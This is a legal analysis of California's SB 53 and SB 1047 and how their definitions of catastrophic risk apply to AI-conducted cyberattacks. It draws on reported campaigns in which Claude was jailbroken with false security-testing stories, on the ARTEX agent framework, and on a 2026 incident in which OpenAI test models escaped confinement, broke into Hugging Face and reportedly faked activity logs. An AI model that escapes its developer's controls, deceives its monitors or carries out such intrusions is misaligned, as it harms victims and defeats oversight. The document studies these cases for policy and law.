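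Choosing between the other two tests is harder. A lifeguard supervises a pool without getting into the water, and by the same logic an attacker who follows an operation closely is supervising it even if the model never needs correcting. The grammar supports this reading. The conduct must have no meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision, so any one of the three is enough to exclude it, and an attacker who never intervenes may still have supervised. The definition therefore probably covers an attack that a person only orders at the start, but not one that a person watches attentively and has the power to stop.

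Being able to stop a model should not count as human oversight unless the person is also watching it. Almost anyone who starts a model can also switch it off, for example by closing a laptop. If that ability alone counted, the condition that the model act without human oversight would exclude nearly every attack except those in which the model had escaped.

The hardest case to classify is an attacker who checks in only occasionally. Over a four-day operation, someone might spend twenty minutes at the keyboard, deciding which of three networks to enter and which stolen files to keep. That is a tiny share of the time, but the decisions have a large effect on the attack. SB 53 provides no measure of human involvement, whether by time or by influence on the attack.

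Oversight can also vary during an attack. A gang might supervise the break-in and then leave the model to spread through the network and erase the backups. SB 53's condition about human oversight applies to "conduct", and the unsupervised part is conduct that would be a cyberattack by itself. If the unsupervised part caused the damage, a court could reasonably treat the attack as meeting the condition.

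A developer would often struggle to tell which of these had happened. It may be able to see from its records when a customer typed something, but it cannot see whether he read what the model wrote in between. If the attacker downloaded the weights and ran the model on his own machines, the developer may have no records at all.

No one has a regular duty to clarify what "meaningful" means. The law, in AGORA's copy, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not of "catastrophic risk". Until a court or the legislature clarifies the term, each company has to interpret it for itself when it assesses a model or considers whether to report an incident.

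### What is a cyberattack, and when has the model carried it out?

The statute does not define "cyberattack" either, but the harm threshold excludes many borderline cases. Scanning a network for weaknesses, for example, will not by itself cause a billion dollars in damage, whether or not it counts as an attack.

The listed crimes also cover some autonomous attacks. Locking a hospital's files and demanding payment would be extortion if a human did it, and emptying bank accounts would be theft, so a model that does either is covered whether or not its conduct is also a cyberattack. Destroying data is not a listed crime, so it counts only if it is a cyberattack, which it is on any ordinary understanding of the term.

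SB 53 is less clear about espionage. If a model copies a chipmaker's designs, most people would call that a cyberattack, but the chipmaker still has its designs, so a developer could argue that there has been no "damage to, or loss of, property". The chipmaker would answer that a secret is intangible property and loses its value when a competitor learns it, but it would have to prove the loss without relying on a fall in its share price.

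Unlike SB 1047's cyber clause, SB 53's entry covers attacks on any target, so an autonomous attack on a clothing retailer qualifies just as one on a power grid does.

The model must also be the one "engaging in" the attack. Suppose a hacker has a model write a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and the hacker then releases it. The worm may spread for weeks without supervision, but it is an ordinary program, not a frontier model, so its spread is not the conduct of the model, which only wrote the code. If the hacker had given a single order and the model had both written and released the worm, the release would have been the model's own conduct and the attack could count.

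Because of this distinction, the September committee analysis does not quite match the enacted text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified the list partly by saying that a frontier model can "write the underlying code for a virus or malware". That reason fits the July entry, which covered assistance, but under the enacted entry, writing the code counts only if the model also attacks with it.

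### How the entry on weapons differs

SB 53 covers a model "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. "Assistance" implies that a human is doing and directing the work, so the test is how good the model's help is.

SB 53 can also cover a model that acts alone, even though it isn't assisting anyone. If an unsupervised model released a nerve agent and killed sixty people, the entry on unsupervised crimes would apply, because the same conduct by a human would be murder. SB 53 therefore counts both human uplift and autonomous conduct for weapons, but only autonomous conduct for hacking, so a model's advice to a hacker who remains in charge doesn't count, however expert it is.

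The difference also changes how much the exclusion for publicly available information matters. The exclusion is an important limit for weapons, because a model may simply repeat a textbook. It now has very little effect for cyberattacks, since information given to a human attacker would not satisfy the cyber entry anyway.

The July text already used the phrase "expert-level" one line above the cyber entry. If the legislature had worried only that the cyber entry would cover ordinary software tools, it could have repeated the phrase there, making the entry "expert-level assistance in a cyberattack". Whether that would have been wise does not affect what the enacted words cover.

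Some supervised cyberattacks might still fall under the weapons entry. Suppose hackers, with expert help from a model, take over the controls of a chemical plant and release chlorine over a town. Chlorine is an industrial product, but deliberately releasing it to kill people arguably makes it a chemical weapon. If so, the model has given expert-level assistance in releasing such a weapon, and the hackers' close supervision is irrelevant. The argument would not work for an attack that caused the same number of deaths by shutting down hospitals.

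### Does a jailbroken model evade control?

The last entry on the list covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and it has no oversight condition. A hacker who wants help from a commercial model usually has to get past its safeguards first, often with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to make the model do what its developer trained it to refuse). If a jailbroken model counts as evading its developer's control, the entry would cover much of what legislators removed when they dropped "assist".

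The argument has some basis in the text. Refusal training and misuse monitoring are among the ways a developer controls its model. And the entry applies if a model evades the control of its developer "or" its user, so a model that obeys its user perfectly could still be evading its developer.

But the model itself has to evade control. In a typical jailbreak, the hacker evades the developer's control, and the model fails by following instructions it should have refused. The law makes a similar distinction in its categories of critical safety incident, which list outsiders' tampering with a model's weights separately from loss of control and from deception by the model.

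If every jailbreak counted as evasion, a developer could also reduce its duties by removing its safeguards. That reading would cover most supervised attacks made with well-protected models, because the attackers would have to defeat the protections, but not the same attacks made with a model that had no safeguards to evade.

Theft of a model's weights raises the same issue more strongly. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that a stolen model may keep some of its safeguards at first, but that someone with full control of it "can train those away". The developer has then lost all control of the model, but because the thief took and retrained it, the model has not evaded anyone on the ordinary meaning of the words.

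The entry more plausibly applies when the model takes part in the deception. Suppose a hacker tells a model to break into a bank, and the model decides on its own to disguise its commands so that the developer's monitoring system will not flag them. The model has acted to escape its developer's control, even though it did so for the hacker. The attack could count under this entry even if the hacker was present the whole time. It would be less clear whether the entry applied if the hacker had thought of the disguise and the model had only carried it out.

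A model can also evade its user. If a criminal orders an attack on one company and the model spreads to five others, ignoring his commands to stop, it has evaded his control. If he never tried to stop it, the model may have exceeded his instructions without evading his control. Chamber of Progress complained in July that evasion of human control was an abstract risk without clear technical criteria. The criticism was fair on this point, because the enacted law uses the term without defining it.

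### Assessing the risk beforehand and reporting the harm afterwards

The oversight condition has different effects before and after an attack. When a company considers the risk before release, nobody yet knows how closely future attackers will supervise the model, but after an attack there are facts about what the people involved did.

The thresholds in a large developer's framework concern whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Suppose that in testing, a model breaks into a simulated corporate network and destroys the data on it after a single instruction. Even if the company expects most criminals to supervise the model so they can choose their victims and avoid getting caught, some may give one order and leave, and the model might also attack something without any order. If either possibility is foreseeable and material, and could cause enough damage, the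 company has a catastrophic risk to assess.

An assessment of this kind also provides information about supervised attacks. Most of the skills that let a model run an operation alone, such as finding a flaw and moving from machine to machine, also make it useful to a hacker who stays in charge. The safeguards overlap too, since a filter that blocks requests to break into networks works whether or not the customer plans to supervise the model.

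A company could still leave much of a model's usefulness to human hackers out of its assessment. A model might be poor at running long operations but very good at finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. If it posed little risk of a catastrophic attack by itself, SB 53 would not require the company to assess how much it could help a skilled team, even if that help were extremely valuable. A company might also argue that an unsupervised catastrophe is not a "material" risk because attackers always supervise their models in practice. As models get better at working alone, fewer of them will fit the first case, and the second argument will become weaker.

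Some companies have considered assistance anyway. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a threshold that Google used in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which covered models that people could use to "significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks", cutting the cost or resources needed by a factor of ten or more. This threshold measures how much a model helps people, and it doesn't require the model to act without human oversight. If a company puts such a threshold in its frontier AI framework, the state can arguably enforce it, since SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. The company might respond that the law defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risk, so anything else in the document is voluntary. It could avoid the dispute by putting its policy on assistance in a separate document.

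After an attack, the developer has to decide whether there has been a critical safety incident. The relevant category is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". It does not cover the $1.5 billion of damage that the second gang did to the payment network, because the gang stayed up all night supervising the model, and the risk the developer had to assess was an attack without meaningful human oversight. Because the model could have carried out the attack alone, the developer may have assessed it for this kind of attack and published a summary, but the category still does not apply. The developer has no duty to report unless another category applies, for instance because the model deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

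The enacted text counts harm from an incident that involves the model "doing" one of the listed things. In the second gang's attack, the model never attacked without supervision, which was the listed thing. The July text would have supported the argument that the risk did materialise, because the gang used the capability that had worried the company. That text defined a dangerous capability by what a model had "the capacity" to do and counted harm from any incident "involving" such a capability.

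The July amendments would also have given the state an earlier warning. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made it a critical safety incident when a model first reached one of its developer's thresholds for a dangerous capability or catastrophic risk. The bill then classed assisting in a cyberattack as a dangerous capability, so a company whose model crossed its threshold for such assistance would have had to tell the Attorney General, even if no attack had taken place. By 5 September, the bill no longer included this category of incident.

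A developer may not know at first whether a human was supervising an attack. The enacted law's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, and the Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected in September that a company might not have all the facts within that time. A cautious company could report early and amend the report later, as the law allows, but a less cautious one could wait, reasoning that it has not discovered a critical safety incident until it establishes that no human was in charge.

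The payment network that was attacked could report the incident to the state directly. But the reporting system must collect "the reasons the incident qualifies", so the network would have to explain why it believed nobody had meaningfully supervised the model. It would know what happened on its own servers, but probably very little about who was using the model.

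## Hacking campaigns that people directed and an AI agent carried out

In 2025 Anthropic documented two hacking campaigns in which people set the goals and its AI model Claude did much of the hacking. Both attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model run commands on a computer. Anthropic had banned the accounts before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not apply to either campaign. Both are still good tests of the law's oversight condition, because each had a human in charge who left a great deal to the model.

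### A criminal with at least seventeen victims

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a single cybercriminal who stole data and threatened to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions, with preferred methods, a way of ranking targets and a false story about authorised security testing. Claude made many of the decisions, such as how to get into a network, which data to take and how to word the threats. It also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. Anthropic did not estimate how much of the work Claude did or list any steps the criminal had to approve. In a sample session summary that Anthropic wrote to illustrate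 the case, the user had "disabled confirmations", which presumably means that Claude no longer asked before acting.

The criminal also seems to have directed Claude closely. Claude helped in real time during break-ins, and the criminal asked for specific help, such as repairs to a hacking tool.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" in this campaign, as quoted in OODA Loop's *vibe hacking is now a top ai threat*. In November the company wrote that humans in the August campaign had been "very much in the loop". Both descriptions can be true, because Klein was talking about who did the work and the November remark was about who directed it. SB 53's condition concerns only who directed the work.

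If the November description is right, a person supervised the attack, so it would not count under SB 53 as either a cyberattack or extortion. This holds even with the confirmations turned off, because a person who keeps reading results and giving new orders is still supervising. However, the sample summary also includes an order to move on to the next victim once the current one is finished. If the criminal ever let Claude work through several victims that way without checking on it, those attacks might meet the condition.

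### The espionage campaign and its approval points

Anthropic detected the second campaign in mid-September 2025. The company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

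The group had built a framework, a program that split each attack into small tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results. Each task looked harmless by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently. According to its shorter summary, people stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", where "campaign" seems to mean the attack on one target. The full report describes what people decided at each stage.

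| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Which organisations to attack |
| Exploring | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Nothing until Claude reported back |
| Breaking in | Found a weakness, then wrote and tested code to exploit it | Whether to go ahead with the break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them to go further, especially into sensitive systems |
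| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take out and keep |
| Keeping records | Documented the attack so that other operators could take over | Nothing |

The approvals were quick. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and people for two to ten minutes. In its example of a database search, Claude worked for two to six hours and people for five to twenty minutes. People therefore contributed about 1 to 14 percent of the combined time in these examples. Anthropic estimated that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort, so people probably spent much of their time on other tasks, such as choosing targets and setting up the attacks.

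### The dispute over how autonomous it was

Anthropic called this the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". Some outside specialists were sceptical, including Dan Tentler, a security researcher who works on complex breaches. He told Ars Technica that month that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things nobody else could get them to do.

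The 80 to 90 percent figure is also hard to check. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests to Claude, but did not explain what it counted as a unit of tactical work. It published the report without the logs that outsiders would need to repeat the estimate.

Anthropic's main evidence of autonomy was speed. At its peak the group's framework made thousands of requests, often several per second, much faster than a person can type. (The summary first gave the rate as thousands per second, and the company corrected it the next day.) This shows that nobody was entering the commands by hand, but someone could still have been supervising, because an ordinary network scanner also sends many requests a second while its user watches the results.

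Anthropic conceded part of the sceptics' case. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. The attackers therefore had to check its results carefully, and the company called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

By late 2026, security companies had documented AI agents attacking far more organisations at once, so doubts about whether models can do this kind of work are out of date. But those later attacks do not establish how closely GTG-1002's operators supervised Claude.

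### Were a few approvals meaningful supervision?

The operators' decisions can be called meaningful because they controlled major steps of the attacks. They chose the victims, and Claude waited for their approval before it broke in, so they could have stopped the attack on any target by refusing. Later they decided whether to use the stolen passwords and which data to keep. The head of an all-human hacking team might reserve the same decisions, and nobody would call that team unsupervised just because its head did not read every command. Claude's mistakes also support this argument, because the operators had to check its claims and so must have read at least some of them with care.

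The case against is that the operators could not follow what Claude was doing. It worked for hours at a time against several targets at once, choosing which weaknesses to try, which machines to enter and which accounts to use. When the operators did check, they had a few minutes and Claude's own report on its work. Since Claude often exaggerated, an operator who relied on the report might not have known what he was approving. The operators' choice of targets does little to answer this objection, because they made it before the attack.

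Some approvals may also have come too late. In the database example, Claude created a hidden account for getting back in and downloaded the results of its search before anyone reviewed its findings. Anthropic did not make clear whether the download went to the attackers' computer. If it did, Claude had already stolen the data before a person approved the theft.

On the published facts, the first argument is stronger for the campaign as a whole, because deciding whether to break into a government agency is a real decision even if it takes only two minutes. The second is more convincing for particular stretches, such as the hours Claude spent in a database. California could argue that such a stretch, taken alone, was unsupervised conduct. A developer would answer that a person had authorised that stage and was waiting to review it.

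If the first argument is right, SB 53's cyberattack entry would not cover the campaign that Anthropic presented as a milestone in autonomous hacking, even if the losses had been enormous. Anthropic's wording would not have helped a court much, because it referred to both "minimal human oversight" and "human supervision" in describing the same operation.

### Who could prove what the operators did

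Records of the approvals would probably settle the question. The most useful records would show whether the operators ever refused a step or changed Claude's plan. If they approved hundreds of steps and rejected none, the approvals would look like a formality, though Claude may simply have made good proposals. It would also help to know how long each operator took to answer, how many attacks he was handling at once, and whether he opened the underlying results or only the summary. The framework's code would show whether it waited for an answer or continued without one after a delay.

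The attackers would have most of this evidence, because they gave their approvals through a framework they had built. Anthropic could see the instructions that reached Claude and when they arrived. But an instruction to proceed might look the same whether a person had thought about it for ten minutes or the framework had sent it automatically. The victims would know even less. Police could seize the attackers' servers, but probably not in a country that sponsored the attack.

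A developer deciding whether to report such an attack under SB 53 would therefore have to judge how well people supervised the agent while seeing only one side of the conversation. Anthropic published far more about GTG-1002 than the law would have required, but its account leaves most of these questions open.

### Attackers' agents in late 2026

GTG-1002 had to build its own framework, but a year later attackers could download ARTEX, an open-source framework released in July 2026. ARTEX coordinates AI agents that look for weaknesses in a network and exploit them. It doesn't include a model, so the user connects it to one. The developer said it was for authorised security testing and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies are still easy to find, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026).

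The clearest evidence of human direction comes from VAPOR PANDA, a Chinese-linked espionage group. The security company CrowdStrike reported in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) that the group ran ARTEX with the Chinese model DeepSeek and another commercial model. According to *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026), the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days in October, and CrowdStrike confirmed that it kept operating inside nine of them after breaking in.

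CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work because the group sometimes left its server exposed. The transcripts contain orders in Chinese, each timestamped and labeled "human instruction". At a pharmaceutical company, for example, the operator told the agents to look for computers that lacked a certain security product. Orders like this change the course of an attack, so they are human intervention in the ordinary sense. The attack on that company would probably fall outside SB 53's cyberattack entry.

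Some of the group's other attacks could meet the oversight condition, even though the one on the pharmaceutical company did not. The agents ran more than 1,500 commands an hour, while a person at a keyboard can run about 40 at most. Trent describes a single operator directing many attacks in parallel and stepping in at decision points. One person could hardly have watched 200 attacks equally closely, so the agents may have attacked some organisations without any human attention.

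Other attackers seem to give less direction. The security company Check Point examined ARTEX from inside attackers' control panels and found that the attackers can set an objective and leave the agents to pursue it, "often with very little human involvement" (*Inside ARTEX*, 2026). On the more plausible readings of "meaningful", this sort of attack probably meets the condition. Check Point counted 1,608 live copies of ARTEX that anyone on the internet could reach, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

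The FBI's alert, dated 13 November, similarly describes ARTEX as needing "minimal human interaction beyond initial objective setting". That is a description of the software, and VAPOR PANDA's operator gave it much more direction than it needed. The alert also covers two other campaigns:

- **South Korean finance:** attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. CrowdStrike recovered session histories from the attackers' own servers, as Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, notes, so there may be a record of what people ordered.
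- **ConnectWise:** attackers compromised a cloud backup service and used it against more than 2,250 customer accounts. The FBI's document describes them as having gained access, while the copy in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempts to sign in.

The general description of ARTEX is not enough to place either campaign on one side of the oversight condition.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It linked the rise to what its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* calls "agentic offensive frameworks", the most prominent of which was ARTEX. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses with familiar tools, but faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply. The agency still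 called the frameworks "an uplift in capability". It thus treats an agent that works largely by itself as help for the person who started it, whereas SB 53 counts the attack only if that person does not then intervene.

The FBI then warned on 5 December of a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. It lists signs that an agent is at work, such as very fast decisions and rapid changes to failed requests. A victim can tell from these signs that a machine carried out the attack, but not whether anyone was supervising it.

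Developers may not know either, because no company has a record of the instructions when attackers run open-weight models on their own machines. Vehent points out that no company can stop these attackers by closing an account. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly choose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash family. Vehent describes the models in the ARTEX campaigns as mid-tier. If they fall short of SB 53's definition of a frontier model, the law would not cover these attacks even if nobody had supervised them.

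## The Hugging Face intrusion: an attack no human ordered

In each of those campaigns, a person had decided to attack someone. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools, without anyone telling them to. The intrusion is the clearest real example so far of the unsupervised conduct in SB 53's cyberattack entry, but California's emergency office concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

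### What happened

To measure how good its models were at hacking, OpenAI gave them a set of test problems called ExploitGym. It switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an environment without direct internet access. The models reached the internet anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI's statement of 21 July (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

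One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to the public. Another was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI said it had never meant to release. Many copies ran at once as separate agents, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, which drew on a later investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

The attack took several days. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

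Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as an autonomous agent system that had run the attack "end to end". The company did not yet know which model was involved, or whether "the attacker" had jailbroken a commercial model or used an open-weight one. It assumed there was an attacker, and from its side it could not tell that nobody had ordered the attack.

The damage was modest. The models got into a limited set of internal datasets and obtained several credentials, and Hugging Face had to rebuild some machines and replace passwords and access tokens. It found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. OpenAI later said its models had also used four accounts on four other services. Neither company put a figure on the losses.

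Other cases soon became public. Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had accessed outside organisations' systems, after a setup mistake left the tests connected to the internet. Meta also disclosed unauthorised access by its models, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. KQED pointed out in July that nobody knows how many similar incidents companies have not disclosed.

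### SB 53's conditions, one by one

SB 53 applies to OpenAI as a large frontier developer, and both models almost certainly exceeded the law's computing threshold. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development and use as well as its deployment, so it doesn't matter that one model was unreleased or that the attack happened during a test. The models contributed materially to the harm because they carried out the attack themselves.

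The oversight condition appears to be met. OpenAI's staff had set the goal of solving the test problems, but nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target or approved any step against it. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have been watching, either. In a letter of 31 July, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), both parties' leaders on a congressional subcommittee wrote that the company had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". They cited a Reuters report in which sources said OpenAI had not noticed for a week.

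A limit that fails is not supervision, and neither is discovering an attack afterwards, though OpenAI could reply that its staff designed the test and its limits and that its security team spotted the unusual activity. Mission Local reported that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. That might support a complaint that the company was careless, but staff who miss or ignore a warning are not overseeing what the models do next.

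The models' actions also seem to fit the last entry on SB 53's list, evading a developer's control, because the models escaped OpenAI's confinement. That entry doesn't require a lack of human oversight, so the event would probably have fitted the list even if an engineer had been watching the whole time.

The intrusion does not meet SB 53's harm threshold. Nobody was hurt, and nothing the companies have disclosed suggests losses close to $1 billion. If the same models had wiped a payment network in the same unsupervised way, that would have been a catastrophe under the law.

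The threshold works differently for forward-looking duties, because a catastrophic risk is something that could happen. OpenAI must send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. After July, it would be hard to write an honest assessment without considering this intrusion, but the summary does not have to describe it.

The state might have learned more if legislators had not dropped a requirement in 2025 that a company report when a model first reached one of the company's own danger thresholds. In August OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

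### The one category that needs no harm

Loss of control would be the natural category for reporting the intrusion, but it requires a death or an injury. That leaves the deception category. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, gives reasons to doubt whether the intrusion meets each element of that category.

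The model must first have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. OpenAI's models got around their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating. But Arnold and Llerena noted that deception is hard to define for an AI agent, especially if it depends on intentions, and that the models may have just used every available means to solve the task. When they wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. According to Mission Local, the METR and Redwood report in late August found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. If OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor the agents, this removes most of the doubt about whether they used deception.

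The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED took SB 53 to exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly and thought it arguably didn't cover the incident, because ExploitGym was meant to bring out hacking in a controlled setting, not an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, and a hacking test is not designed to elicit that.

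Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element to satisfy. They argued that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little, and that an intrusion with limited losses and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. The wording adds another difficulty, because the model must use deception "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk. A developer could argue that the deception itself must demonstrate this risk, however alarming the hacking was.

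A decent argument on the other side is that this category was written for events that have not yet done great harm, so the small losses should not count for much. The models did to a real company, on a small scale, what they would have to do on a large scale to cause the catastrophe the law describes. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and wrote that it implied "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". Given this and the faked logs, a regulator could reasonably find that all the elements were met, though a company's lawyers could just as reasonably advise that they were not.

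Arnold and Llerena objected that the whole arrangement is circular. A developer must know whether its model deceived it and how much the risk has increased before it can tell whether it has to report, but reports are meant to help establish these things. They also pointed out that a mandatory report has to include little more than the date and a brief summary. OpenAI's voluntary statement contained much more.

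Anthropic's three incidents fit the deception category less well. Its models reached the internet through a mistake in the test setup, so there is less reason to think they deceived anyone to get there.

### The official view

On 10 August two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told them that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reported.

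The word "threshold" suggests that Snow was thinking of the amount of harm. The California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing likewise described the law as requiring reports of incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It did not mention deception, the one category that could have applied. If the office relied on a similar summary, it may never have considered that category. Snow also spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs. His statement is good evidence of how the office reads the law, but weaker evidence that the reading is right, and a court would not have to follow it.

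A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that lawmakers had not meant SB 53 to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is true, and it would be a good answer if someone had hacked OpenAI, but here the company's own models did the hacking. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said more broadly at the hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

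### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident because it had "multiple state pathways" that could trigger it. Whether he is right depends on what "covered" means, because the bill defined a reportable incident separately from a critical harm.

The intrusion was not a critical harm, because it caused no mass casualties and far less than $500 million of damage. The bill's ban on unreasonably risky uses might not have prohibited the test either, because it did not apply to "reasonable evaluation" of a model. But a prosecutor could have argued that a hacking test with inadequate containment was not reasonable.

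The reporting duty was much broader. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways:

- a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user";
- theft, malicious use, escape or similar compromise of a model's weights;
- "the critical failure of technical or administrative controls";
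- unauthorised use of a model "to cause or materially enable critical harm".

The first and third both fit. OpenAI's staff had asked the models to solve test problems, not to break into another company, and the controls meant to contain the models had failed.

Wiener is probably right about reporting, though the bill's wording left room for dispute over whether the intrusion "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. Hundreds of agents attacking a real company with stolen credentials were surely more likely to cause a disaster than the same agents inside a test environment. But Arnold and Llerena's point about the distance between this event and a catastrophe applies here too, and OpenAI could also have argued that the intrusion only revealed an existing risk.

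| | SB 53's deception category | SB 1047's safety incident |
|---|---|---|
| What must have happened | The model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Any of the four events listed above |
| Link to a catastrophe | Demonstrates "materially increased" risk | "Demonstrably increases" the risk |
| Incidents during tests | Excluded if the test was designed to elicit the deception | No exclusion |
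| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after learning of it, or of facts supporting a reasonable belief in it |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General |

If the irregular activity that OpenAI detected in May was serious enough, the "reasonable belief" rule might have required the company to report it weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

SB 1047's definition of a safety incident also covered some attacks that people direct. A criminal's unauthorised use of a model could have counted even if the criminal closely supervised the model. It is less clear whether a critical harm would have had to occur first or whether a serious attempt was enough.

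Reporting alone would not have prevented the intrusion. Nathan Calvin, who helped promote the bill and is now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill's audits and its duty to take preventive measures might have helped. The bill required annual outside audits from January 2026, and an auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's test environment was weak, but nobody can know.

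### The state's investigation and lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Fifteen states joined in demanding information from the company, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office.

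In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. The suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance and accuses it of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

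Those two claims do not depend on SB 53's definitions, so the state can win on them without proving a billion dollars of damage or showing that nobody was supervising the models. But a lawsuit is no substitute for a rule that gets the information to the state. A lawsuit comes after the event, and this one followed an incident that Hugging Face and OpenAI had chosen to make public.

### Proposals to change the law

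On 21 August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to strengthen it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the company wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

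OpenAI's definition fits the Hugging Face intrusion almost exactly. It requires no injury or minimum loss, and its proposed wording does not mention human oversight, so it would also cover a break-in that an engineer ordered during a test. However, the proposal concerns models still in training or evaluation, so it would not cover a criminal who used a released model to attack a hospital, whether or not he supervised the model. The 

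proposed duty is also to monitor for incidents, which is not the same as a duty to report them.

Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the safeguards might also be necessary. OpenAI itself argued in 2025 that young companies could not absorb the costs of compliance. The objection is weaker if the new duties apply only to developers above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million.

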